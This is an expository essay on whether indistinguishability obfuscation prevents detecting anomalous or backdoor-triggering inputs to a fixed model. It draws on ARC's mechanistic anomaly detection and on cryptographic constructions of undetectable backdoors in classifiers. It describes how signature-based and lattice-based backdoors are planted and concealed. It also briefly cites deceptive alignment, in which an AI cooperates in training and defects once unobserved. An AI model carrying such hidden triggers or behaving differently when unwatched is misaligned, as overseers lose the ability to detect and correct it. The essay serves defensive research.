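# Why indistinguishability obfuscation alone does not rule out flagging anomalous inputs to a fixed model

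## Circuits, equivalent programs and computational indistinguishability

Program obfuscation is a branch of cryptography that aims to rewrite a program so that it still runs correctly but its code reveals as little as possible about how it works. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is one precise version of this aim. Roughly, it hides which of two programs with identical behaviour an obfuscated program came from.

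Detecting anomalous inputs is a different task, in which someone has a program, often a trained machine learning model, and wants to know whether it does something out of the ordinary on one particular input. The usual worry is a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who alters a model so that it changes its answer on a secret trigger but behaves normally almost everywhere else, and a defender who must spot the trigger when it arrives. The paper proves that if iO and one-way functions both exist, no efficient defender can do this for programs in general.

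The proof of that result uses both assumptions, and iO alone establishes much less than the summary "obfuscation defeats detection" implies. Explaining why requires a little complexity theory and cryptography.

### Circuits and their wires

The standard mathematical model of a program is a Boolean circuit, which Arora and Barak (2007) define in *Computational Complexity* as a directed graph with no cycles. Some nodes hold the input bits. Every other node is a gate that computes the AND or OR of two incoming bits, or the NOT of one. One or more of the nodes supply the output. The connections between nodes are called wires, and an internal wire carries an intermediate result from one gate to another.

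Because the graph has no loops, one can evaluate the gates in an order where each gate's input bits are computed before the gate itself. A circuit and an input therefore determine the bit on every internal wire as well as the output, and anyone who has the diagram can compute all of those bits with about as much computation as running the circuit once.

A circuit's size is its number of gates. (Arora and Barak also count input nodes, which makes no difference when comparing circuits with the same inputs.) Considering only circuits loses very little generality. Arora and Barak note that a computation that finishes in time T on a chip of size C can be done by a circuit of size at most proportional to C times T. This applies to trained neural networks, since they run on chips.

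Two circuits are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, even if their internal wires carry different bits.

### Three small circuits

Three circuits on the input bits x1, x2 and x3 are enough to show most of what matters.

- C0 computes x1 AND x2, and ignores x3.
- C1 computes (x1 AND x2 AND x3) OR (x1 AND x2 AND NOT x3).
- C2 computes the same function as C0 except at one input, x* = 101, where it flips the output.

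A circuit can also take the form of a short program with one line per gate, as in the University of Washington's *Lecture 2*. Here are the three in that form:

| Line | C0 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = x1 AND x2 | a = x1 AND x2 | a = x1 AND x2 |
| 2 | b = a AND x1 | b = a AND x3 | b = NOT x2 |
| 3 | c = b AND x2 | c = x1 AND x2 | c = x1 AND b |
| 4 | d = c AND x1 | d = NOT x3 | d = c AND x3 |
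| 5 | e = d AND x2 | e = c AND d | e = d AND x3 |
| 6 | output = e AND x1 | output = b OR e | output = a OR e |

C0 needs only its first line. The other five are padding. Each combines the running result with a bit that result already depends on, which leaves it unchanged. In C2, only the fifth line is padding. The padding brings all three circuits to six gates, because iO's guarantee applies only to circuits of equal size. Garg (2026), in *A Course in Theory of Cryptography*, notes that this requirement is not very restrictive, since one can always pad the smaller circuit.

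With three input bits there are eight possible inputs, and running the circuits on all of them gives:

| x1 x2 x3 | C0 | C1 | C1, wire b | C1, wire e | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 (x*) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

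The columns for C0 and C1 match in every row, so the two circuits are functionally equivalent. C2 differs from both in the row for 101, and a single difference rules out equivalence. In backdoor terminology, C0 is the reference function, C2 is the tampered version, and 101 is the trigger.

C1 outputs 1 on both of the last two rows, but the 1 arrives through wire b on 111 and through wire e on 110. A computation's mechanism on a given input is the part responsible for the output. C1 therefore reaches the same answer by two mechanisms, depending on x3. A standard method produces circuits like this. The University of Waterloo's *Boolean Circuits & Formulas* explains how to turn any table of outputs into a circuit by writing one AND clause for every row with output 1, then joining the clauses with OR. Applying this method to the column for C0 gives the formula for C1.

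Equivalence is easy to check for the toy circuits only because they have three input bits, so the truth table has just eight rows. With n bits the table has 2ⁿ rows, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 100. If a 100-bit version of C2 differs from its reference function at a single input, someone who tries a billion random inputs has less than one chance in 10²¹ of finding it. Cryptography relies on tasks like this becoming infeasible as n grows, and its definitions deliberately ignore small cases like the ones in the table.

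### What "cannot tell apart" means

Most cryptographic guarantees fail against an observer with unlimited time, who could try every key. The definitions therefore limit the observer to "efficient" algorithms, meaning those that run in polynomial time. For some constant c, such an algorithm halts within nᶜ steps on inputs of length n. It may toss coins, and in Garg's preferred version it may also use a polynomial amount of precomputed advice for each input length.

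The definitions also allow tiny probabilities of failure. A quantity that depends on n is negligible if, for every constant c, it eventually drops below 1/nᶜ and stays there. The standard example is 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 10, 2⁻ⁿ and 1/n³ are both about one in a thousand. At n = 100, 1/n³ is one in a million, while 2⁻ⁿ is less than one in 10³⁰. Multiplying a negligible quantity by any polynomial leaves it negligible, so an efficient observer can't make a negligible chance non-negligible by trying repeatedly.

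Take two ways of producing random data, X and Y, and an algorithm A that reads one sample and outputs 0 or 1. The advantage of A is the gap between how often it outputs 1 on the two sources:

advantage of A = | Pr[A(X) = 1] − Pr[A(Y) = 1] |

X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient A has negligible advantage. Suppose a fair coin decides whether A gets a sample from X or from Y, and A must identify the source. A is right with probability at most one half plus half its advantage, so if its advantage is negligible, it does at most negligibly better than random guessing.

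If X and Y are indistinguishable, the results of running any efficient program P on them are also indistinguishable. Otherwise, an observer could tell X from Y by running P and looking at the results. Garg calls this the Sunglass Lemma because two things that look alike still look alike through sunglasses.

Computational indistinguishability is defined for distributions, and it isn't a useful notion for two known, fixed strings. If s and t are different strings, an algorithm with a copy of s written into it can tell them apart every time. Indistinguishability here requires randomness that the observer doesn't know, such as a secret key or an obfuscator's coin tosses. To evaluate a claim that two things "look the same" to an efficient observer, we need to know which distributions are being compared and what information the observer already has.

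### Chains of small steps

Proofs that two distributions X and Y are indistinguishable usually use a hybrid argument. They build a chain of intermediate distributions, called hybrids, from X to Y and show that no efficient algorithm can tell adjacent distributions apart.

Garg's simplest case is the claim that if one sample of X looks like one sample of Y, then many samples of X look like many samples of Y. For three samples the chain is

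(X, X, X) → (Y, X, X) → (Y, Y, X) → (Y, Y, Y)

and each arrow changes one slot. Suppose some algorithm A separates the two ends with advantage ε. The advantages along the arrows must add up to at least ε, so at least one arrow has advantage ε/3 or more. Say it is the middle one. Then one can build a distinguisher for a single sample: take the unknown sample, put it in the middle slot, fill the first slot with a fresh Y and the last with a fresh X, and run A on the triple. If the unknown sample came from X, A sees the second link of the chain; if it came from Y, A sees the third. So A's success on triples becomes success on single samples, which the starting assumption rules out.

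The same arithmetic works for any polynomial number of steps. A thousand steps with advantage 2⁻¹⁰⁰ each add up to less than 2⁻⁹⁰. It fails for chains of exponential length, because 2ⁿ steps with advantage 2⁻ⁿ each can add up to 1.

Shoup (2004), in *Sequences of Games*, advises making each change in a proof so small that its analysis is nearly obvious. He sorts the permitted changes into three kinds by what justifies them. Some rely on an assumption that two distributions are indistinguishable. Others rely on two versions of an experiment running identically unless a very unlikely event occurs. The rest only compute the same quantity in a different way. This sorting helps when reading a proof about obfuscation because it shows which assumption justifies each step. A step that replaces a circuit with an equivalent one can rely on iO. If a step changes the circuit's output on even one input,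 the definition of iO does not cover it, and the step needs another justification.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom functions

In many proofs that "somewhere else" is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. For example, a website stores a scrambled version of each password. When a user logs in, the site quickly scrambles what the user typed and compares the results. A thief who steals the scrambled list should find it infeasible to work back to passwords that fit. Formally, an efficiently computable function f is one-way if, for a random x, every efficient algorithm given f(x) has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to f(x).

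Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is itself an open problem. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist because, after decades of trying, nobody has found an efficient way to invert some of the candidates. One candidate raises a fixed element g of a suitable group to a secret power x. Recovering x from the result is the discrete logarithm problem.

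A one-way function only has to be hard to invert on random inputs, so the definition allows rare exceptions. Garg shows that a one-way function stays one-way even if you overwrite it at a chosen input, or at exponentially many, because a random input almost never lands on the overwritten part. Anomaly detection is entirely about rare exceptions, so it is not obvious in advance how much an average-case guarantee will help or hurt it.

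A pseudorandom function is a keyed function that looks random to anyone without the key. For example, a shop that wants an unguessable voucher code for every customer number could toss coins for each customer and store the codes in an enormous list, or it could pick one short secret key K and compute each code from K and the customer number. If the computation is a pseudorandom function, a customer who has seen many codes can't efficiently distinguish the shop's method from the coin-tossed list, and so can't predict the next code. Writing down a truly random function from n bits to n bits takes n·2ⁿ bits, while the key takes only n.

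The classic construction of a pseudorandom function, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali in 1986, starts from a generator G that stretches n random-looking bits into 2n. G0 is the left half of its output and G1 is the right half. To evaluate the function at 101, we start from the key K and apply G1, then G0, then G1. The input bits trace a path down a binary tree with the key at the root, and the value at the end of the path is the output. The proof that the function looks random uses a hybrid argument, which Shoup cites as an early and clear one, and replaces computed values in the tree with truly random ones a little at a time. The generator can be built from a one-way function, so assuming one-way functions exist is enough to get pseudorandom functions, a result Christiano and colleagues use in their proofs.

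The guarantee covers only an observer who can submit inputs and see outputs. It doesn't apply to someone who can read K in the circuit, because they can compute every value themselves. Obfuscation is used to hide the key in a circuit that other people can read.

### Two questions about a program

Suppose an engineer receives a program and knows that it is an obfuscated version of either C0 or C1, two circuits that give the same output on every input. The engineer cannot tell which circuit it came from by running it on test inputs. If the program was obfuscated with iO, no efficient analysis of the code will help either.

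Another engineer has a program that is already running and has just received an input. The program might be C1 and the input 110, where wire e does what wire b does on 111, or the program might be C2 and the input 101. The engineer wants to know whether this program handles this input unusually, and may not care where the program came from or how else someone could have written it.

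## What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

The engineer who has to guess whether a program came from C0 or C1 is playing the game that defines iO. The definition comes from Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper they first presented in 2001. An obfuscator in their sense is an algorithm that takes a circuit C, may toss coins, and returns another circuit, iO(C). An efficient indistinguishability obfuscator runs in polynomial time and meets these conditions:

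- Preserved behaviour: iO(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- Polynomial slowdown: for some fixed polynomial p, iO(C) has at most p(|C|) gates, where |C| is the number of gates in C.
- Indistinguishability: if A and B are functionally equivalent and have the same size, then every efficient algorithm D has negligible advantage | Pr[D(iO(A)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(B)) = 1] |.

In the original definition, "negligible" is measured relative to the size of the circuits, so padding a circuit increases security. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gives the obfuscator a separate security parameter, λ, which the user can raise without changing the circuit. Toy circuits with six gates need this later definition because their size never grows.

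Written as a game, the indistinguishability condition looks like this:

1. Someone picks two circuits A and B with the same number of gates and the same output on every input.
2. A referee tosses a fair coin, runs iO on A or on B accordingly, and hands over the resulting program P.
3. The distinguisher receives P, A, B and any notes left by whoever picked the circuits. It can run P on inputs of its choice and read every gate.
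4. It outputs one guess, "A" or "B".

The obfuscator is secure if no efficient distinguisher is right with probability more than negligibly above one half.

The notes in step 3 can include a particular input, as they do in Christiano and colleagues' proof. So iO's guarantee holds even when the distinguisher knows which input somebody cares about, provided A and B agree on every input, including that one.

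The obfuscator's randomness must stay secret, because a distinguisher with access to it could rerun iO on A and check whether the result is P. A deterministic obfuscator is open to the same attack unless it produces the same output for A and B.

### The game on the three circuits

Before obfuscation, C0 and C1 are easy to tell apart because C1 contains a NOT gate and C0 doesn't. After obfuscation, neither counting NOT gates nor searching for a wire that carries x1 AND x2 AND x3 helps. Any efficient test comes out positive on iO(C1) almost exactly as often as on iO(C0), even though C0 never reads x3.

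The obfuscated program need not look scrambled, though. An obfuscator that returned C0 for every six-gate circuit equivalent to C0 would make this pair perfectly indistinguishable. Barak and colleagues generalize this with an obfuscator that returns the alphabetically first circuit of the same size that computes the same function. Equivalent circuits of equal size then produce identical outputs, so even a distinguisher with unlimited time can only guess. The search takes exponential time, so this iO is inefficient. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007) point out in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* that it may also reveal a small circuit for the function, which for some functions is a great deal of information.

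If C2 replaces C1, the distinguisher runs P on 101 and guesses C2 when the output is 1. It is always right, because the obfuscator preserves behaviour and C0 and C2 disagree on that input. This doesn't break iO, because iO's guarantee covers only pairs of circuits that agree on every input.

In the 100-bit version of C2, a distinguisher that doesn't know x* has almost no chance of finding it by trying inputs, so it might well fail to tell the obfuscations apart. But iO doesn't guarantee that it will fail. Barak and colleagues state that their definition gives no a priori guarantee about circuits that compute different functions. An obfuscator can satisfy the definition whether it hides the altered input or leaves it visible.

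Barak and colleagues' discussion of software watermarks shows the same limit. Suppose a vendor hides an identifying mark in a program without changing what it computes. An efficient iO removes the mark, because the obfuscated marked program looks like an obfuscation of the unmarked one, padded to the same size. They note that this argument fails if the vendor makes the mark by changing the output at a random input, and suggest that obfuscation might then help to hide the mark. Such a mark is very close in structure to a backdoor, and the definition of iO leaves open whether obfuscation hides it.

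### Best-possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum restate the guarantee in terms of what a reader can learn from the obfuscated program. They call an obfuscator best-possible if anything an efficient algorithm can learn from iO(A) can also be learned efficiently from any equivalent circuit B of the same size as A. Formally, for every efficient learner L there is an efficient simulator S such that L(iO(A)) and S(B) are computationally indistinguishable for all such A and B. The obfuscated program may still leak a lot of information, but only information that B also leaks.

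For efficient obfuscators, best-possible obfuscation is provably equivalent to iO. iO implies best-possible obfuscation because the simulator S can obfuscate B itself and run the learner L on the result. Its output, L(iO(B)), is indistinguishable from L(iO(A)) because iO(B) is indistinguishable from iO(A). The converse follows from the case where the learner outputs the program it receives. The obfuscations of A and B are then both indistinguishable from S(B), and therefore from each other.

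In the toy case, anyone who has C0 in plain form can compute iO(C0), which is indistinguishable from iO(C1). So iO(C1) reveals nothing that C0 doesn't. C0 reveals that the function is x1 AND x2, and iO(C1) may reveal that too. iO conceals the fact that whoever wrote C1 included x3.

This guarantee can be very useful. Suppose a login program A stores a random password p in plain text and outputs 1 if the user types p. Program B stores only f(p), where f is a one-way function that never maps two passwords to the same value, and outputs 1 if applying f to the user's input gives f(p). If we pad A to the size of B, the two programs are equivalent circuits of equal size.

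Recovering p from iO(A) must be infeasible, because an algorithm that could do it could also be used to invert f. The algorithm would work on iO(B) too, and anyone can build iO(B) from f(p) alone. The obfuscator therefore protects a password that A stores in plain text, but this argument depends on f being hard to invert.

The same reasoning applies to any secret. If some equivalent circuit of the same size hides the secret, iO hides it too. iO cannot hide a secret that every equivalent circuit reveals, because the obfuscated program is itself an equivalent circuit. Barak and colleagues construct functions with such a secret: the original source code can be reconstructed from any efficient program that computes the function. They use these functions to show that a stronger goal, virtual black-box obfuscation, is impossible in general.

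Sometimes a circuit that contains a secret is equivalent to one that doesn't. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) uses this to encrypt a bit b using a logical formula. The circuit takes a proposed solution to the formula and outputs b if the solution works, or an error symbol if it doesn't. If the formula has no solution, the circuits containing b = 0 and b = 1 both output the error symbol on every input, so they are equivalent and iO hides which bit is inside. If the formula has a solution, anyone who knows it can read b.

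Barak and colleagues also have a version of the comparison for circuits that aren't equivalent. Suppose some other obfuscator O makes O(A) and O(B) look alike even though A and B differ on some input. Pad A and B to the size of O(A) and O(B), which must be equal, and apply iO:

iO(padded A) ≈ iO(O(A)) ≈ iO(O(B)) ≈ iO(padded B)

iO justifies the outer two steps. The middle step changes the function, and only the assumption about O justifies it. So if any method can make a 100-bit C2 look like its reference function, iO with enough padding can do so too. Whether any method can is a separate question, and iO doesn't answer it.

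### When each function has only one circuit

An obfuscator can satisfy the definition and hide nothing. For example, the identity map, which returns its input unchanged, is a perfect indistinguishability obfuscator for the class containing only C0 and C2. It preserves behaviour and adds no gates. Within this class, C0 and C2 are each equivalent only to themselves, so the distinguisher's advantage is exactly 0 on every equivalent pair. Yet the obfuscated version of C2 is C2 itself, and lines 2 to 4 of that program compute x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3, which reveals the trigger 101.

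The example depends on each function in the class having just one circuit. If C1 is added to the class, the identity map no longer qualifies, because a distinguisher can tell C0 from C1 by counting NOT gates.

Goldwasser and Rothblum analyse a natural class with nearly this property. An ordered binary decision diagram is a flowchart that reads the input bits in a fixed order and branches on each. Every function has a unique smallest diagram, and for diagrams of polynomial size, an efficient algorithm can find it. An obfuscator that outputs this smallest diagram is therefore a perfect iO, and it leaves diagrams that are already smallest unchanged. If such a diagram accepts only a single secret input, anyone can read that input by following the path to "accept".

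General circuits have no known standard form that an efficient algorithm can compute, so an obfuscator must make equivalent circuits indistinguishable by other means. Garg and colleagues note that building iO for any natural class without such a standard form was an open problem from 2001 until their paper.

### From the definition to constructions

Barak and colleagues said their hope that anyone could achieve iO was "very slight". There was also little demand for it. Goldreich, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, admitted in his comments on Garg and colleagues' paper that he had been very sceptical that iO would have applications.

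Garg and colleagues gave a candidate construction for all polynomial-size circuits. They start with shallow circuits, whose depth grows only logarithmically. Barrington's theorem turns such a circuit into a long product of matrices, in which an input bit selects one of two matrices at each position. The product is the identity matrix exactly when the circuit outputs 0. The obfuscator randomises the matrices and encodes their entries so that a user can multiply them in the intended order and check the result, but ideally learns nothing else. Garg and colleagues then use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, to extend the method to deeper circuits.

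The encoding's security rested on a new algebraic assumption, which Garg and colleagues supported with a proof that covers a restricted family of attacks. Other constructions followed, each with assumptions invented for the purpose, and Jain and colleagues report that cryptanalysts broke several of them.

Jain and colleagues' own construction was a large improvement because its four assumptions all had a history outside obfuscation. Each one says, roughly, that some structured data looks random:

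- SXDH concerns two groups linked by a special kind of multiplication. In each group with generator g, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ for random x and y cannot tell gˣʸ from a random element.
- Learning with errors (LWE) says that many linear equations in a secret vector look random once each has a small random error.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN), here over large fields, is similar, but most of the equations are exact and a sparse random selection has arbitrary errors.
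- The last assumption is that there is a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to n^(1+τ) for some τ > 0, although each output bit depends on only a constant number of input bits.

The theorem requires the four assumptions to hold against attackers with subexponential running time, such as 2 to the power λᶜ for some small constant c > 0, which is a stronger requirement than the usual polynomial one. With only polynomial hardness, Jain and colleagues obtain functional encryption, in which a key reveals one chosen function of the encrypted data, but not iO. Nobody has proved any of the four assumptions, so iO remains conditional. Still, the evidence for it is much better than it was in 2013, since a break of LWE, for example, would affect large parts of cryptography unrelated to obfuscation.

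### Quantum attacks

A large quantum computer could compute discrete logarithms, which would break SXDH. In *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*, Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) note that the constructions from well-founded assumptions are currently insecure against quantum adversaries, and propose a replacement based on lattice problems. It relies partly on a new assumption, equivocal LWE.

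Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) point out that no lattice-based iO candidate so far rests on standard assumptions, and that many of the newly invented assumptions have already failed. They show that, if LWE has subexponential security, obfuscating pseudorandom functions under a suitable average-case definition of iO would be enough to get iO for all circuits. Nobody has yet obfuscated pseudorandom functions in this sense from standard post-quantum assumptions, and they call the existence of post-quantum iO the main pressing question in the area.

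*Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026) studies the limits of proof techniques for quantum iO. A falsifiable assumption is one that an efficient game can test, and a black-box reduction is a procedure that turns any attacker on a scheme into an attacker on the assumption. The paper pairs an attacker of unlimited power with an efficient imitation that the reduction cannot distinguish from the original. If the reduction works with the original attacker, it also works with the imitation, and together the reduction and the imitation form an efficient attack on the assumption. So either no such reduction exists or the assumption is false. This result does not affect Jain and colleagues' theorem about ordinary circuits.

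### Running costs

Polynomial slowdown is a weak requirement in practice, because a slowdown of any fixed power of the circuit's size satisfies it. *Idea* (2015), an early benchmark of Garg and colleagues' candidate obfuscator, found that the candidate was far from practical.

Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) open *Diamond iO*, last revised in June 2026, by stating that iO "remains far from practical". Many schemes build iO from functional encryption by running the encryption algorithm recursively for each input bit, which takes a great deal of computation. Suegami and colleagues replace the recursion with matrix products and estimate that this makes the conversion from functional encryption to iO at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster.

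The rest of the computation is still enormous. The improved step is estimated to take less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the total evaluation time. Even if that step were a single operation, the whole evaluation would need more than 10³³ operations, which would take over thirty million years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ per second. The scheme's security also depends on a new assumption, all-product LWE.

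Machina iO, a team at the Ethereum Foundation, is trying to write working iO code anyway. The podcast newsletter *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* covers this work, which is at a very early stage, and describes truly practical iO as still a long way off. PSE, the group that includes the team, aimed in its 2026 roadmap to obfuscate and run programs with 64 or more input bits by the third quarter of that year.

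## What a detector of anomalous inputs is asked to do

*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, describes the problem of deciding whether a running program is handling its latest input unusually. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which roughly means extracting what a model has inferred about the world.

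### The normal reason

ARC's running example is a diamond in a vault. Several cameras point at the diamond, and a machine learning model is very good at predicting what they will show over the next hour. The owner wants to use these predictions to tell whether the diamond is safe. But the footage would look the same if a thief swapped the diamond for a good fake or tampered with the cameras, so the model can make the same prediction whether the diamond is safe or gone.

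In general, the problem has these ingredients:

- f is a function that gives a number for each input. It combines the model with some property of its output, such as how safe the diamond appears in the predicted video.
- D is a set of trusted inputs. In the example, whenever the diamond appears to stay in the vault on an input from D, it really does stay.
- x* is a new input on which the diamond again appears to stay.

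The detector has to determine whether f(x*) takes its value for the normal reason, meaning the reason that explains f's behaviour on D. ARC also gives a quantitative version, in which the detector should determine how much of the difference between f(x*) and E[f], the average of f on D, comes from the mechanisms that explain f's variation on D.

"Reason" here means an explanation in terms of the model's weights and the inputs. The training history could also explain the predictions, since training pushed the model to match reality, but ARC sets that history aside because the weights alone determine what the model computes.

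In the vault, the normal reason might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames of video. The image doesn't change, but the arrangement of atoms does, so the normal explanation no longer applies. ARC argues that this holds even for an atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances don't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement behind.

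This differs from ordinary outlier detection, which looks for inputs that are unusual in themselves. A model can process such inputs in the normal way, and it can also process an ordinary-looking input abnormally.

Take the circuit C1 as an example, and suppose D contains only inputs with x3 = 1. Whenever C1 outputs 1 on D, the 1 arrives through wire b. On 110, the 1 arrives through wire e, so a mechanistic detector should flag 110, even though C0 gives the same output. If D also contained 110, both wires would count as normal. Whether an input is anomalous therefore depends on the trusted data as well as on the circuit.

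Large models don't have two labelled wires, and ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it had no adequate definition of "explanation". It was trying to base one on heuristic arguments, and thought that causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, might also work. It also said that finding explanations for real models might be impossible.

Backdoors let researchers study the problem without settling what an explanation is. In ARC's backdoor attack detection task, an experimenter trains f to do some job on clean data and also to output large numbers on a separate backdoor dataset. The detector must recognise inputs where f's output is large because of the backdoor. Since the experimenter inserted the backdoor, they can easily check whether a detector works. ARC suggests making the task harder by having the defender commit to a detection algorithm before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor.

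### The runtime detection game

Christiano and colleagues turned this into a formal game. It is about runtime detection, in which the defender has to judge a particular input for a particular model. Fix a class F of functions from n-bit inputs to 0 or 1, such as all circuits up to some size. The game goes as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
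2. A referee draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*, also from F. To be valid, f* must disagree with f at x*, and must disagree with f on a random input with probability at most ε.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin and gives the defender either f with a fresh random input x, or f* with the trigger x*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects. It should accept (f, x) and reject (f*, x*). If f* isn't valid, the defender wins the second case automatically.

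The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Whether such a strategy exists, and whether it can run efficiently, depends on F and ε.

For example, the attacker might choose C0 and the uniform distribution over the eight inputs. If the referee draws 101, the attacker can respond with C2, which disagrees with C0 on one input in eight and so is valid if ε is at least 1/8. The defender sees either C0 with a random input or C2 with 101. It never holds both circuits, so it can't compare them. It receives the code of the circuit it holds, the output on the given input, ε and δ, and random examples of the function's behaviour.

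In the 100-bit version of C2, finding the trigger by trying inputs was hopeless. Here the referee gives the defender the trigger, and the defender only has to recognise it.

### Why the trigger must be random

The order of the steps matters, and Christiano and colleagues show what goes wrong if the attacker sees the trigger before choosing f. Let F contain the functions that output 1 on exactly one input, and let inputs be uniformly random. If the trigger is 101, the attacker chooses an f that outputs 1 only on 101 and an f* that outputs 1 only on some other random input, say 010. Then f and f* disagree at the trigger and at only one other input.

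Whatever the coin toss, the defender now sees a function that accepts one random input, along with an unrelated random input. The two cases have the same distribution, so even a defender with unlimited time can only guess. To make the distributions exactly equal, the attacker draws the input that f* accepts from all inputs, and changes f if the draw happens to be the trigger. Without hiding anything in the code, the attacker has made f behave unusually at 101 and then removed that behavior, which is the reverse of inserting a backdoor.

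Under the real rules, the attacker must choose f before the referee draws x*. With n-bit inputs, f almost certainly outputs 0 on x*, so f* must output 1 there. The only function in F that does this outputs 1 on x* and 0 on every other input. The defender can therefore reject whenever the function it receives outputs 1 on the accompanying input, and it will be wrong with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

So the random draw breaks the symmetry between f and f*. It also rules out an attacker who picks a trigger to exploit a weakness in the defender's strategy. Christiano and colleagues admit that this restriction doesn't fit every case they care about. They are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system cooperates during training and stops cooperating when it detects that training is over. In that case, nobody draws the trigger at random, and the bad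 behaviour depends on the model's architecture and training data.

### Holding the model fixed

A defender can sometimes win this game without judging the input. The coin toss changes the function as well as the input, so if f* contains visible signs of tampering, the defender can reject based on those alone. The owner of the vault doesn't have this option, because the predictor is the same model whether or not someone steals the diamond.

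A variant of the game, which isn't Christiano and colleagues' own but is close to ARC's backdoor attack detection task, removes this shortcut:

1. A setup procedure produces one model M, a way to sample normal inputs and a way to sample anomalous inputs. The samplers may use secrets that M's maker kept.
2. A referee tosses a fair coin and draws either a normal input x or an anomalous input x*.
3. The detector receives M and the drawn input, along with some normal inputs as trusted data, and says which kind of input it has.

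For a detector A, the advantage is

| Pr[A(M, x) = 1] − Pr[A(M, x*) = 1] |

Because the same M appears in both terms, a detector that ignores the drawn input has an advantage of exactly 0, no matter what it computes from M's code.

An input can be anomalous because M's output on it differs from the reference function's, as C2's does on 101, or because M computes the correct output by a special mechanism, as C1 does on 110. The game is informative about M only if a detector can't tell anomalous inputs from normal ones by looking at the inputs alone. If every anomalous input began with 1 and every normal input with 0, a detector could win without M.

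| | iO game | Runtime detection game | Fixed-model variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The circuit before obfuscation, A or B | The function and the input together, (f, x) or (f*, x*) | The input alone, (M, x) or (M, x*) |
| What the player receives | The obfuscated program, plain copies of A and B, and any notes | The code of one function, one input, and random examples | The code of M, one input, and trusted normal inputs |
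| What the player must decide | Which circuit did the program come from? | Is this input a trigger for this function? | Does M handle this input in the normal way? |
| Toy instance | iO(C0) or iO(C1) | C0 with a random input, or C2 with 101 | C1 with 111, or C1 with 110 |

Any input in the iO game's notes is the same whichever circuit the referee obfuscates.

### Undetectable backdoors and static detection

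Cryptographers' proofs that some backdoors are undetectable concern static detection, in which the defender gets a model and has to decide whether it contains a backdoor without seeing a trigger. ARC expected recognising an attack to be "radically easier" than finding a backdoor in a model "at rest".

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest firm can keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the dishonest firm's models from honestly trained ones. The algorithm may only query the model in the definition of black-box undetectability, but may also read the weights in the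 white-box definition.

The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The firm adds a routine that treats part of the classifier's input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the routine sets the classifier's output. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, even if it can read the altered classifier's code. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist.

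A detector that receives a triggering input can run the checking routine, because the public key is in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that anyone with this key can recognise valid message-signature pairs, though only the holder of the secret key can produce them. They don't try to hide the routine from someone reading the code. A white-box runtime detector can therefore easily catch this backdoor, even though it is black-box undetectable to a static detector.

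The second construction is white-box undetectable. It applies to random Fourier feature networks, which compute the cosines of many randomly weighted sums of the inputs and output the sign of a weighted total of those cosines. The firm trains the network honestly on the client's data and tampers only with the random number generator that supplies the first layer of weights. If certain lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting weights from random ones. But adding a secret vector, the backdoor key, to any input flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the network's output.

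Here, a triggered input is the original input plus the key, so someone who has both inputs can find the key by subtraction. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that an observer who has seen one backdoored input can activate the backdoor on any other.

It's less clear whether a detector could recognise a triggered input on its own. Even knowing the key doesn't immediately help, since adding it flips the answer on both ordinary and triggered inputs. The undetectability theorem leaves this open because its distinguisher never receives a trigger.

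Goldwasser and colleagues also propose a runtime defence that does not rely on detection. It averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, which removes the effect of small perturbations if the true function is smooth enough. They warn that an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger perturbation.

Goldwasser and colleagues' signature backdoor, unlike their Fourier backdoor, is non-replicable: seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. They asked whether a backdoor for a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. They considered obfuscation but judged iO's guarantee too weak for white-box undetectability, because an obfuscated model needn't look anything like a normally trained one.

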